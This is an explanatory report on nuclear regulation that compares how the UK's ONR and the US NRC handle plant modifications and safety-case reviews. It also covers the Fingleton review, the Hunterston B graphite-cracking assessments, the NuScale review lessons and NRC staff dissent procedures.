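An American licensee would find that the new timers affect how the plant controls a design function, so it could not screen the change out. The technical specifications might require each pump to start within ten seconds, and the new timers can meet that limit. Most of the eight questions would be easy to answer, because the timers do not cause accidents, and if the pumps start on time, the consequences of an accident stay the same.

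The sixth question is the difficult one. If a software fault could plausibly stop both pumps, the malfunction has a result that the safety analysis report does not cover, and the company needs an amendment. It could avoid needing one by buying the second timer from a different manufacturer with different software, or by showing that a shared fault is extremely unlikely. Then it could fit the timers without asking the NRC, which might first learn of them from a short summary up to two years later.

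Both systems can therefore catch the shared software, but they would treat an improved design differently. If the company eliminated the shared fault, the change could still go to ONR in the UK, because its category depends on what would happen if the work went wrong. The American rule would let the company proceed without permission, because the plant would still match the accepted analysis. This saves the regulator a great deal of work, but the company's answers then depend on how complete that analysis is.

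### How a change ends up in the wrong category

The category or screening decision determines who reviews a change, so a mistake in that decision can keep the change from the reviewer who would have noticed the mistake. In the timer example, a busy engineer might record the change as a like-for-like replacement because the new units fit the same sockets and do the same job. If the change were then placed in category 3, it might never reach a software specialist or ONR.

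A company can also split a large change into small ones. Fitting one new timer looks fairly harmless if the other pump still has its old one, and a second proposal a year later might look just as harmless. ONR tells its inspectors to check that companies have not split up high-category modifications inappropriately, and that a "master" proposal covers the overall effect where necessary. Companies should also keep a register of current and planned changes, so that two teams do not make conflicting changes to connected equipment.

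Small changes can add up even when nobody intends to split a larger one. Under the American rule, the baseline for each new evaluation includes the changes the company has already made. If a company treated a 10% increase in the frequency of an accident as minimal, ten such increases would multiply the frequency by about 2.6 (1.1^10). Someone might notice the pattern in the reports to the NRC, but they would have to read several years of them together.

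In the UK, the company's own reviewers should question a modification's category before work starts. ONR warns in its guidance on classification that inadequate internal challenge and advice has contributed to major accidents. ONR inspectors later select a sample of open modifications and check how each was classified and whether the company approved it before work began. A sample can show that a company classifies changes carelessly, but it can easily miss a single bad decision among hundreds of good ones.

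The best-known American dispute over such a decision concerns San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California. Its owner, Southern California Edison, installed new steam generators at two reactors in 2010 and 2011. The NRC approved some related changes to the technical specifications, but the company relied on 10 CFR 50.59 to adopt the overall design without seeking the NRC's permission. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in thousands of others. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013.

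The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that a 2009 inspection had missed weaknesses in the company's screening and evaluation. But a full application might not have prevented the damage. The tubes wore out because they vibrated in a way that the manufacturer's computer model had not predicted, so NRC staff would have had to find the fault in the model.

### How much should go to the regulator?

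In 2025 the UK government asked an independent taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to review nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), published that November, makes 47 recommendations. Fingleton argues that the UK has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation is central to the problem. He blames companies as well as regulators. Companies often add safety measures or paperwork because they expect this to be cheaper than arguing with regulators, who rarely tell them they have done too much.

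One company told the taskforce that it had rejected a cheaper way of building in factory-made modules, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said nobody had asked it. ONR inspectors questioned how a proposed reactor would lift its spent fuel. One alternative would have required a ramp structure 230 metres long, but ONR eventually accepted the original design. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, by contrast, argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

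These examples support Fingleton's claim that companies should argue more, but they are weaker evidence that ONR sees too many plant modifications, because they mostly concern new designs and buildings. The report also doesn't cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly to protect the people who supplied it.

Fingleton's recommendations on safety cases would leave the modification categories unchanged. He wants shorter cases that operators can use, and less repetition between reviewers. In the defence sector, he recommends that the people closest to the work do most of the technical review. A second group would check the process and assess selected high-risk areas, and a third would check that the overall arrangements work. He also wants companies to stop applying nuclear procedures to ordinary hazards. This could include disapplying licence conditions where they are irrelevant.

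Cutting repeat technical reviews would free scarce specialists, but it would also remove a second chance to find mistakes. Checking that the process was followed is a poor substitute. An auditor could confirm that the timer proposal had every required signature without noticing that both timers ran the same software.

ONR defended its role but accepted some of the criticism. In *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, Grant (2025) wrote on the regulator's behalf that independent assessment "remains central". She agreed that companies do not often challenge ONR's decisions, and reported that a review of ONR's culture had found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion.

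The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle in November 2025 and published its plans the following March in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). The government calls for concise safety cases that companies own and understand, with new methods fully in use by summer 2027. It promises to support companies and regulators in disapplying licence conditions where they are not relevant, such as for some work with scaffolding and lifting equipment. It also plans legislation to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions, and a Nuclear Commission by summer 2028 to settle disagreements between regulators.

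The government calls this smarter regulation and denies that it is deregulation. In his foreword, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, proposes that decisions adding cost and delay "with little meaningful benefit" should not proceed. This test is harder to apply to reviews than to equipment, because most reviews of minor changes find nothing serious and nobody knows beforehand which ones will find a serious problem.

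ONR has backed the reforms. *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reports that senior executives have committed to simplifying their safety cases. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, told S&P Global that the change would need a "mindset shift" by both regulators and industry. In its April guide to condition 22, issued a month after the government's plans, ONR still tells inspectors to expect classification by unmitigated consequence.

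*The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, by London barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, accepts that the reforms may reduce the burden on licensees, but argues that safety cases will still have to be detailed and technical enough to satisfy ONR. An earlier review by BEIS, then the business department, was more favourable to the existing system. After interviews with more than 40 outsiders, *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022) found ONR effective and proposed no change to its form or function.

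Fingleton does not dispute ONR's competence, and reports that most of the organisations he consulted trust UK regulators. He disagrees with the more cautious view mainly about whether the extra scrutiny is worth its cost. Both sides could better judge what ONR should review if it published how often its reviews of category 1 changes found a serious fault that INSA had missed, and how often its samples found changes in too low a category.

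## How inspectors at the UK regulator assess a safety case

When a safety case reaches ONR, specialist inspectors decide how much of it to examine and judge whether it justifies what the licensee wants to do. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022), written by a principal inspector at ONR, explains how they should do this, with particular attention to how inspectors can keep their own thinking independent of the safety case.

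ONR does not assess every safety case it receives. It usually chooses cases by their safety significance, but it may also choose one because it is novel. In April 2025, the Hunterston B power station in Scotland asked ONR to agree to a safety case covering the period after all fuel had been removed from the site. The hazard was fairly low and the case was in category 2, but ONR decided to assess it because it was the first of its kind for EDF's fleet of advanced gas-cooled reactors.

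### Expectations before reading

By this stage the licensee should normally have approved the case through its own process, including INSA, and ONR must base its final assessment on the approved version.

The inspector first checks that the case is complete and coherent enough to assess. Dallas says inspectors should not be too reluctant to reject a case that fails this check, as long as they explain the specific shortfalls and remember that the licensee wrote the case for its own staff. Warning signs include a mass of data with little reasoning and a long argument with little data.

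The inspector works out what the case should contain before reading much further. Dallas thinks an inspector who has read little of the documentation should be able to identify the legal requirements, the relevant good practice and the topics the case must cover.

Suppose a licensee wants to keep running a reactor whose graphite core has started to crack. The inspector might list what the safety case should cover, including how many bricks have cracked, how fast the number is growing, whether one crack can start another, whether pieces can break off, what an earthquake would do, and how the operators would notice if the forecast of cracking were wrong. The inspector then looks for each item in the case, and would immediately notice if loose pieces of graphite were missing from it.

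An inspector who simply started reading at page one could easily overlook a missing topic because, unlike a wrong number, it leaves nothing on the page to check. Dallas warns that omissions are often the most serious shortcomings.

The list also helps inspectors find unstated assumptions in the safety case. For example, if the inspector expected cracks to spread between bricks and the company's forecast treats each brick separately, the company has to explain why. Dallas advises inspectors to repeat the exercise as they learn more about the case, and to test any assumptions they find.

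The method depends on what the inspector knows. Two engineers with the same training may leave the same item off their lists, and comparing the lists won't reveal the omission. ONR inspectors have the advantage of seeing cases from across the industry, and they can hire outside specialists for advice, but only ONR staff can make the regulatory decision.

Licensees often present their case to the inspector at a meeting, which Dallas recommends as a quick way to understand it. Writing the list before that meeting would make sense, since a good presentation can also persuade the inspector that the licensee has chosen the right topics.

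### What a small sample can find

Inspectors can rarely read a whole safety case, and they rarely need to. They review the main claims and arguments broadly, then sample mostly from the parts that are most significant, novel or uncertain. They may also take a few samples from less important areas.

Dallas recommends a technique called the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow topic and traces it down to the original evidence. To test a claim that operators can start a pump within ten minutes, an inspector might go from the top-level report to the fault analysis, then to the written procedure, the training records and the timings from individual drills. If the ten-minute figure comes from an old report on a different control room, the inspector has reason to doubt both the claim and how the company checks its references elsewhere.

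Inspectors also use samples to compare the paperwork with the plant. Dallas says three or four samples are generally enough for most inspection purposes. Some simple arithmetic, which is illustrative and not from ONR, shows what that many samples can find.

Suppose an inspector samples four items at random, and a fraction *p* of all items have a particular flaw. Each sampled item is free of the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that at least one has it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^4. This is 76% if 30% of items have the flaw, but only 19% if 5% do. In the 5% case, the inspector would need to sample 59 items to have a 95% chance of including one with the flaw.

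Four samples are therefore a reasonable way to find a bad habit, such as operators routinely skipping a check, but a poor way to find an isolated mistake. Dallas says that a weakness found by sampling is very unlikely to be an isolated case. The arithmetic supports this, but partly because a small sample seldom includes isolated weaknesses.

Inspectors should do better than these figures suggest, because they don't choose samples at random. If they correctly guess which parts of a case are weak, they can find a rare flaw with a few samples. Dallas wants the inspector to choose the samples, or at least to make sure the licensee cannot pick favourable ones.

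When time is short, inspectors should take fewer samples and examine each as thoroughly as before. Suppose again that 30% of items have a flaw, but a quick look reveals it only one time in three. Eight quick looks have a 57% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 76% for four thorough ones. Once an inspector finds a weakness, more samples can show how widespread it is, and these can be quick because the inspector knows what to look for.

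### Answers, promises and the real plant

An assessment usually raises questions for the licensee. Sometimes an engineer answers one in a meeting without a document to support the answer. If the point is central to the case, the inspector should insist on evidence, even if the licensee has to repeat the work behind the original statement.

The inspector may accept the engineer's word on a less important point. This is easier to justify if the statement is simple and factual, if the engineer has direct knowledge of the subject and the authority to speak for the company, or if an earlier inspection confirmed the answer. The record should name the person who gave the assurance, which makes the statement traceable and reminds the engineer that it is formal.

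A licensee that accepts a criticism may ask the inspector how to fix the problem. Dallas tells inspectors to be constructive and to explain what the law requires, but not to prescribe a solution. An inspector who designed the remedy would later have to judge it, which is the same difficulty an INSA assessor faces.

The plant may not match the documents. Builders may have departed from the design, or operators may have found a quicker way to do a job. Inspectors should therefore check specific claims on site, for example by watching a drill that the case relies on. If the licensee is not following its safety case, the inspector responsible for the site decides whether to take enforcement action.

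Several specialists usually assess different parts of an important case, and each may assume that another is covering a topic on the boundary between their parts. Dallas asks them to agree at the start who will cover what. Licensees may also press for a quick answer. Their deadlines can affect which case ONR looks at first, but should not affect how much it examines or how deeply.

### Green, amber or red

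The inspector rates each formal assessment, using the grades in Dallas's guide:

| Rating | What the inspector found | ONR's response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The case generally meets good practice, with minor shortfalls at most | No formal action; recommend permission |
| Amber | A significant shortfall, or a case that needed a lot of intervention from ONR | Seek improvement; consider withholding permission |
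| Red | Major inadequacies that need prompt action | Demand improvement; withhold permission; order a shutdown if the case was meant to justify continued operation |

The rating applies to the case as the licensee first formally submitted it. If the licensee makes major improvements at ONR's request, ONR may give permission and still rate the case amber. This makes the rating a rough measure of the licensee's own process, including its internal reviewers. Dallas says that when a case needed significant changes, ONR should follow up the failing in that process. Since licensees rarely publish their assessors' reports, an amber rating is also one of the few public signs that internal reviewers passed a weak case.

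ONR has its own procedures for peer-reviewing assessments and settling disagreements between inspectors. A project inspector brings the specialists' conclusions together and recommends a decision, which ONR normally carries out through a licence instrument. A court could later review that decision, or an inquiry could examine it after an accident. Dallas advises inspectors to keep thorough records because any accident would probably happen long after the assessment, when memories have faded.

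### The 2026 draft principles

Inspectors judge a case mainly against ONR's Safety Assessment Principles. Most of these are guidance, and a licensee can meet the law in another way. Inspectors pick the relevant principles and should care more about the overall balance of safety than about whether the case strictly satisfies each one.

In the draft of the 2026 edition, ONR says that a safety case should be:

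- accurate, so that it matches the plant, its people and its processes
- usable by everyone who needs it
- complete in its coverage of activities, faults, hazards and legal requirements
- evidential, with facts that a reader can verify behind each argument
- robust, applying sound safety principles such as having several layers of protection
- integrated with the cases for connected facilities and services
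- balanced about its strengths, weaknesses and uncertainties
- forward-thinking, covering the plant's whole life, including decommissioning
- implementable, so that staff can tell what they must do to make the claims true.

Dallas's 2022 rating guide lists eight similar qualities. The draft replaces "intelligible" with "usable" and "valid" with "accurate", and adds "implementable". These changes fit the government's wish for cases that operators can use. An inspector could test whether a case is implementable by picking an assumption in it and asking to see the instruction that keeps that assumption true.

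The draft calls for openness about artificial intelligence where AI has a substantial influence on the content or analysis of a case. The principle does not define "substantial", but correcting grammar presumably doesn't count, while producing a first list of possible faults probably does. Disclosure would help inspectors choose what to sample. For example, they might check that the references in an AI-written passage support its claims. The final edition may differ from this consultation draft.

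### Assessing a design before there is a site

ONR can also assess a reactor design before anyone has applied to build it at a particular site, through a voluntary process called Generic Design Assessment. ONR looks at safety and security, while the environmental regulators look at matters such as waste and discharges. After the scope is agreed, the regulators assess the fundamentals of the design and then the details, so serious objections should emerge while the design is still cheap to change.

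According to the UK Government, the regulators finished assessing the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, in February 2022. They gave the developers two certificates, one for safety and security and one for environmental protection. These did not permit anyone to build the reactor. A future operator would still need a site licence and a safety case covering the local ground, flood risk, cooling water and its own ability to run the plant.

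This division of work avoids repeating the whole assessment at every site, but it relies on the design staying the same. Each change an operator makes could undermine part of the earlier assessment. The reforms that followed the Fingleton review may change the process.

### Cracks in the core at Hunterston B

ONR has published unusually detailed reports that show how its inspectors applied the method to a difficult case, two reactors at Hunterston B. Reactors 3 and 4 each had a core of about 3,000 graphite bricks, stacked to form vertical channels for the fuel and control rods. The graphite slowed the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. Keys fitted into slots in the bricks, called keyways, and held the channels in line. Control rods had to drop into their channels to shut the reactor down, and a badly distorted core could block them.

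Engineers had long known that radiation would shrink the bricks and eventually crack them, starting at the keyways. EDF therefore had to show that a reactor with a cracked core could still shut down and cool its fuel, even after an earthquake of a severity expected only once in 10,000 years.

According to ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), EDF's safety case for Reactor 3 said that EDF intended to operate with no more than 350 cracked bricks, although its analysis showed that the core could tolerate 700. EDF left this margin in case the forecasts were wrong.

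In March 2018, EDF shut down Reactor 3 and inspected 28 fuel channels, two more than it had planned. It had told ONR beforehand how it would respond to different results, including that it would need a new safety case if it found more than 13 newly cracked bricks. ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019) records that EDF found 25. Fourteen had cracked in the expected way, but the other 11 had cracked because a crack in another brick had opened and put them under stress. EDF's forecasting program, CrackSim, had not allowed for this. After the 2018 inspections, EDF estimated that the whole core had up to 505 cracked bricks, which was above its operating limit but below the 700 it had shown to be tolerable.

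EDF kept the reactor shut and eventually inspected about 30% of its fuel channels. It found small pieces of loose graphite, which might block the flow of cooling gas, and partly cracked bricks whose cracks could grow and split them into three or more pieces. EDF had considered bricks like these eight years earlier, but the safety case did not justify running the reactor with them.

### Four months for Reactor 4

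EDF next shut down and inspected Reactor 4, which was about nine months behind Reactor 3 in its ageing, and estimated that it had up to 319 cracked bricks. EDF asked ONR for permission to run Reactor 4 for about four more months. At the end of that period, its core should still have had fewer cracks than Reactor 3's had in 2018. Because Reactor 3 had aged further, its core showed ONR what condition to expect in Reactor 4's.

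ONR divided the assessment among three specialists, one each in graphite, civil engineering and how faults develop. The graphite inspector went through EDF's arguments in turn and also examined topics that the case had not covered well. Several of the inspector's questions led EDF to do new work.

CrackSim assigned zero probability to an intact brick splitting into three or more pieces at once. ONR's independent graphite committee questioned this, citing a brick that was intact in 2017 and a year later had two full-height cracks and three partial ones. The committee thought sudden splitting was very unlikely, but did not accept that it was impossible. EDF reran its forecasts with the possibility included, and the results stayed within the proposed limits.

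The inspector also found a claim without evidence. EDF said the core could tolerate 200 bricks with cracks more than 12 millimetres wide, but none of the earthquake calculations that used its latest model of the building included cracks that wide. When ONR raised this, EDF ran ten more calculations with cracks of 18 millimetres. An important key failed in one of them, and the inspector concluded that EDF could no longer assume that no such key would fail. The inspector was still satisfied that the control rods would enter the core.

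A third question was about the earthquake itself. ONR had earlier asked EDF to improve its model so that keys could break during the shaking. ONR measured distortion on a scale where 1 is the most a channel can bend before a control rod can no longer follow it, and in one calculation with the improved model the distortion reached 1.54. EDF then revised its model of the building around the core, which greatly reduced the predicted shaking. In a comparable calculation the distortion fell to 0.22.

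A reviewer should look closely when a company changes an assumption after getting a bad result. ONR's civil engineering inspector assessed the revised building model separately and was satisfied with it, but warned that EDF had used only its best estimate of the building's properties. Using more pessimistic values raised the distortion from about 0.2 to 0.4, which still left a large margin.

EDF had also argued that keeping the reactor shut until it had better evidence on multiply cracked bricks would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, which is the ALARP test for ruling out a safety measure. The graphite inspector accepted EDF's simplified model of these bricks for four months, but recommended that EDF plan to replace the model before asking for more time.

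ONR rated the graphite safety case amber and, in August 2019, allowed four months of operation. It warned in *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019) that "the longer term condition of the reactor remains uncertain".

ONR's review of the earthquake model missed some problems. Between the two cases, EDF itself found that it had underestimated the shaking because the model did not properly include the building's rocking motion. It also found that the keys joining each brick to those above and below could be up to 45% weaker than it had assumed. Neither problem was in the evidence that ONR accepted for Reactor 4. Large safety margins exist partly to cover mistakes that neither the company nor the regulator has noticed.

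### Six months for Reactor 3

Reactor 3 was harder to judge because no reactor in the fleet had a more heavily cracked core that could show how the cracking would progress. The case EDF sent to ONR in June 2019 no longer set an operating limit on the number of cracks. Instead, it forecast the state of the core after six months and compared this with a much more damaged core, with 1,331 cracked bricks, that EDF's calculations showed to be tolerable.

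The graphite inspector concentrated on whether the forecast was cautious enough, whether loose graphite was likely to cause trouble, and whether the fuel and control rods could still move freely. The inspector also asked EDF to update its forecast with results from the January 2020 inspection of Reactor 4. Statisticians at the Health and Safety Laboratory, who advised ONR, made their own forecast from the same data. ONR's *An operational safety case for Hunterston B R3 to a core burn-up* (2020) compares the two:

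| Bricks in Reactor 3 after six months | EDF's forecast | ONR's advisers' forecast | Level EDF's analysis showed to be tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cracked bricks | 781 | 760 | 1,331 |
| One crack, open more than 12 mm | 22 | 2 | 200 |
| Two or more cracks | 49 | 45 | 300 |
| Three or more cracks | 9 | 24 | 100 |

The forecasts are set high enough that, if the model is right, the true number has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being larger. The two teams nearly agree on the total, but that is the least important row, because a brick with one narrow crack behaves almost like an intact one. They disagree much more about the worst bricks, since inspectors had seen so few of them. Even the higher figure in each row is far below the tolerable level. But both teams relied on the same inspections, so their agreement does little to rule out a type of cracking that nobody had yet seen.

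The stronger shaking and weaker keys created a new problem for the earthquake analysis. Overloaded keys might crack more bricks during the earthquake, damaging the core further while the control rods were entering it. The graphite inspector did not think EDF's original case dealt with this well enough. EDF then calculated that an earthquake could add up to 100 bricks with two or more cracks to the 49 already forecast, for a total of at most about 150, half the tolerable number.

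The inspector accepted this, but noted that EDF had shown no margin beyond the 1,331 level and that its method was approaching the limit of what it could support. A case for running the reactor longer would have to identify the main uncertainties and estimate their combined effect.

Another concern was that an unlucky arrangement of cracks might distort the channels far more than a typical one. EDF had modelled ten random arrangements, then extended the set to 50 and found no more outliers. Some caution seems warranted, because if one arrangement in 20 were an outlier, 40 new ones would include none about 13% of the time. The inspector also thought outliers were plausible and did not rely on them being rare. For normal operation, the margin was large enough even if the distortion doubled.

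The specialist inspectors took care to identify where one's conclusions relied on another's. The fault studies inspector's conclusions depended on the graphite inspector being satisfied that the control rods would enter the reactor core and that loose graphite would not become much more common. The project inspector had to confirm both points before ONR could agree to the restart.

Reactor 3 also had protection that the main argument did not rely on. Twelve of its 81 control rods were more flexible than the rest and could shut the reactor down by themselves even if the core was more distorted than expected. A separate system could then inject nitrogen to keep it shut down.

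### What EDF's own reviewers contributed

Before submitting the Reactor 3 case, EDF Energy said it had allowed more time for internal assessment, including by independent experts. ONR later confirmed EDF had followed its own process. The company supplied an INSA statement and the minutes of a nuclear safety committee meeting on 23 April 2020. ONR did not publish what the INSA assessors or the committee said, so outsiders cannot tell whether they raised the same concerns about earthquakes, or what they had persuaded EDF to fix earlier.

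ONR rated the Reactor 3 case amber too, because it had needed significant extra evidence. In both cases, EDF's process approved a graphite argument that ONR's inspectors at first found insufficient. The internal reviewers may have been too easily satisfied. Or the explanation may be that the problem was new and exceptionally difficult, and that ONR could call on university experts and its own statisticians. Publishing the INSA statements would help distinguish between these explanations.

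### The decision

EDF made its formal request for Reactor 3 on 6 May 2020, and ONR's report recommending agreement is dated 27 August. ONR (2020) announced that the reactor could run until its total output reached 16.425 terawatt-days, a measure of the heat the core has produced over its life. That allowed about six months of operation. Limiting output makes more sense than setting a date, because the graphite ages mainly while the reactor is running. EDF would then have to inspect the core again and make a new safety case before running the reactor any longer.

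Reactor 3 had been shut for more than two years before it was permitted to run for those six months. ONR's review accounted for only part of that time, much of which went on inspections and on building a safety case that did not exist in March 2018. The short permission limited how far the core could depart from the forecast before someone examined it again.

A similar assessment, ONR's *Agreement to EC 367341* (September 2020), covered returning Reactor 4 to service, up to 16.25 terawatt-days. In April 2021, ONR reported on a case for operating both reactors for a final period, with limits of 16.7 terawatt-days for Reactor 3 and 16.52 for Reactor 4. The station stopped generating in 2022.

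## How US regulatory staff review a reactor application

An NRC reviewer works from a prepared list, the Standard Review Plan, whereas an ONR inspector decides what a safety case should cover. The NRC first issued the plan in 1975 and has revised it many times. Its 19 chapters cover a water-cooled reactor and its site. Each section sets out what the reviewer should examine, what criteria the design should meet, how to check them and what the staff should be able to conclude. The plan is guidance, so a company may meet the regulations in another way, but it must identify where its design departs from the criteria and justify the alternative.

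Some of the criteria are very specific. To check the claim that the fuel cladding never gets hot enough to fail, a reviewer would turn to section 4.4, which covers removing heat from the core. A company can meet that section's criteria by showing, with 95% confidence, that the hottest fuel rod has at least a 95% chance of avoiding the film of steam that would make it overheat. This applies to normal operation and to the faults a designer should expect.

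Companies use similar statistics to show that cladding temperature would stay below the 2,200°F limit after a loss of coolant. They often run a computer model at least 59 times, varying the uncertain inputs at random. As with an inspector's random sample of 59 items, this gives about a 95% chance of including at least one of the hottest 5% of possible results. If the hottest run stays below the limit, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible results do too, provided the model is right.

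### From application to vote

The staff first check whether the application is complete enough to review, which usually takes about two months. If it is, they formally accept it and set a schedule. Accepting an incomplete application can waste a lot of time. In June 2020, the NRC accepted an application from Oklo, a company developing a small reactor cooled by liquid metal. It rejected the application in January 2022 because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the equipment that would deal with them.

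A project manager then sends each chapter to the branch that specialises in it. Reviewers who need more from the company can send it a formal written question, called a request for additional information. For example, a reviewer might ask why steam-film measurements made at low pressure apply to the reactor, and the answer would become part of the application.

Reviewers can also hold an audit, in which they read the company's calculations and test reports, often in an online reading room, and question the engineers who wrote them. This is usually faster than exchanging letters. But reviewers can base a safety finding only on information the company has formally submitted, so they ask it to submit the important parts of what they saw.

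The staff may run confirmatory calculations for the most important or uncertain results, using the NRC's own computer codes, such as TRACE, which models how water and steam move through a reactor. A separate code can reveal mistakes that rechecking the company's arithmetic would miss, although it may rely on the same experiments as the company's code.

The staff write up their findings in a safety evaluation report. They list open questions in an early draft and resolve them in a later one, which the ACRS reviews before the staff issue the final report. Other staff review the project's environmental effects.

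Up to two hearings follow. In a contested hearing, people with a stake in the project, such as neighbours or a state government, challenge specific points before a panel of judges. In a mandatory hearing, the commissioners examine whether the staff's review was adequate. The commissioners then vote on whether to authorise the permit or licence.

The law has required the mandatory hearing for construction permits and combined licences even when nobody asks for one (American Nuclear Society, *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills*). Kim Schrier, a Democratic congresswoman, wants to end this requirement and said that such hearings had delayed three advanced reactors that nobody opposed (Office of Rep. Scott Peters, *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*). The argument for keeping the hearings is that they make the commissioners question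 the staff before voting. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule that took effect in May, keeps the hearings but gives the agency more choice in how to run them.

### Time, hours and money

In *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026) calculated how long the NRC took to review applications since 2000. Meserve is a former chairman of the NRC. The table combines some of their figures with the NRC's own figures for NuScale and more recent ones from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors.

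| Application | Approval sought | Length of review |
|---|---|---|
| Eight projects licensed since 2000 | Combined licence to build and operate | 85 months on average, from acceptance to licence |
| NuScale | Certification of a design | 42 months, to the final safety evaluation |
| Kairos Hermes | Construction permit | 18 months to the final safety evaluation, about 24 to the permit |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | Construction permit | 10 months to the final safety evaluation, about 14 to the permit |
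| TerraPower | Construction permit | 18 months, against 27 planned |
| Long Mott | Construction permit | 18.5 months expected |
| Clinch River | Construction permit | 17 months expected |

Reviews have become faster, but by less than the table suggests. A combined licence covers both construction and operation, whereas a company can get a construction permit before finishing the design and leave some questions for the operating licence. Applicants also caused some of the older delays. The company behind the North Anna project in Virginia switched reactors three years into the review and switched back three years later. The two Hermes projects are a fairer comparison because they use the same type of reactor. The second safety review took a little over half as long as the first.

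The NRC charges applicants by the hour for most of this work. NuScale said in 2018 that the staff had spent about 115,000 hours on the first of six phases of their review of its design. At the NRC's rate then of about $270 an hour, that would cost roughly $31 million. In 2021, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, complained that reviews were heading towards $100 million for each new design, compared with roughly $50 million for Westinghouse's AP1000, a large conventional reactor. The institute thought $10 million and less than two years would be reasonable.

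NuScale said that preparing its application and getting it through review cost more than half a billion dollars in total. Most of that was probably the company's own work, some of which it would have had to do anyway to design a reactor. A cheaper NRC review would therefore save only part of the total, unless the NRC also asked for less evidence.

### What the staff learned from NuScale

NuScale designed a small reactor whose cooling water circulates by natural convection, without pumps. The NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of the design on schedule in August 2020, but the rule certifying it did not follow until January 2023. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) draws on more than 40 comments from people who worked on the review.

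The biggest problem was that NuScale had not finished the design when it applied. It was still working on the piping, and it had not completed tests of a new kind of valve in the emergency cooling system. When the test results came in, NuScale had to change the valve system and redo some of its analysis, and the staff had to review the new version. The staff kept a list to track 29 especially difficult issues, and considered it one of the more useful things they did because managers paid attention to those issues early.

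The staff also found that they had sent many formal questions when they might have learned what to ask from an audit. They had proposed that NuScale answer within 30 days, but NuScale wanted 60 days and met that deadline about 70% of the time. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest issues. The staff now recommend agreeing at the start on what each side expects, and tracking the questions and answers.

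The managers knew the review's progress and the hours it had used, but had no good way to connect the two. They exceeded their internal estimates before they noticed the problem. They also couldn't show that the hours had gone to the parts of the design that mattered most for safety. Near the end of the review, they began checking hours against progress every two weeks and stopped staff from charging time to completed parts of the review.

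NuScale wanted a formal way to appeal the staff's interpretations of the rules. It argued that the staff's demands grew from one applicant to the next without anyone asking whether they improved safety. The staff rejected the proposal because a company could already take a dispute to senior managers or the commissioners, as NuScale often had. A formal appeal would take time, but it would also leave a public record of which demands had been worth making.

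### Where written criteria help, and where they don't

Written criteria make a review predictable. A company can read section 4.4 of the plan years before it applies and design its experiments to meet the criterion. Written criteria also make the review easier to check, because anyone can compare the published safety evaluation with the plan and see whether the staff skipped a topic. ONR's method depends more on what each inspector thinks to ask.

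But the Standard Review Plan was written for large water-cooled reactors. It has a chapter on electric power because those reactors need electricity to cool the fuel after an accident. NuScale designed its reactor to be safe without electricity, so the staff could not sensibly judge the power chapter of its application until they had reviewed the cooling systems and accident analysis in other chapters. A reviewer who started with the usual criteria could spend months on equipment that hardly affected safety.

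The new valve system raised a similar difficulty. The NRC normally assumes that one safety component fails in addition to whatever starts an accident. The emergency cooling valves open if the plant loses power, and each has a smaller block valve that keeps it from opening while the reactor is still at high pressure. It was unclear whether the analysis had to assume that a block valve failed. The question went to the commissioners, who decided in 2019 that it did not.

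A British inspector would also have had to ask how reliable the block valve was, but could have treated the single-failure principle as one consideration among several, without a decision from the top of the agency. The American approach took longer, but it produced a public decision that later applicants could cite.

Written criteria can also split one problem among several chapters. The argument that the fuel stays cool depends on the heat limits in chapter 4, the protection system in chapter 7, the analysis of faults in chapter 15 and the operators' actions in chapter 18. Each reviewer may find that a chapter meets its criteria even though it relies on an assumption from another reviewer's chapter. Bowen and colleagues describe the NRC's process as "often siloed and compliance based". The NRC staff partly agreed, saying that NuScale reviewers did not always know how much their topic mattered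 to the whole design.

The staff's remedy is a small multidisciplinary team that starts work before the application arrives and follows the design as it changes. In March 2026 the NRC also finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that can apply to any reactor technology and put more emphasis on what a reactor must achieve. This emphasis moves American practice closer to British practice and means reviewers will more often have to judge whether an unfamiliar argument is good enough.

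### How staff record disagreement

An NRC safety evaluation needs agreement, or concurrence, from several people before the agency issues it. An employee who worked on the document and thinks it is wrong can file a written objection, called a non-concurrence. Managers discuss the objection with the employee and write a response. The official responsible for the document then reads both and decides whether to change the document.

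An employee who disagrees with a decision the NRC has already made can submit a differing professional opinion. The NRC normally appoints a panel of people not involved in the decision, and the employee can suggest one of them. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides what to do, and the employee can appeal to someone more senior. The NRC can publish the papers from either process if the employee agrees and the papers contain nothing confidential.

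Neither a non-concurrence nor a differing professional opinion gives the employee a veto. Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both. He argued that faults near the plant could shake it harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should not run until the NRC had dealt with this. His non-concurrence did not change the agency's position, so he submitted a differing professional opinion in 2013. The panel that reviewed it disagreed with him, the NRC's top staff manager rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant continued to operate.

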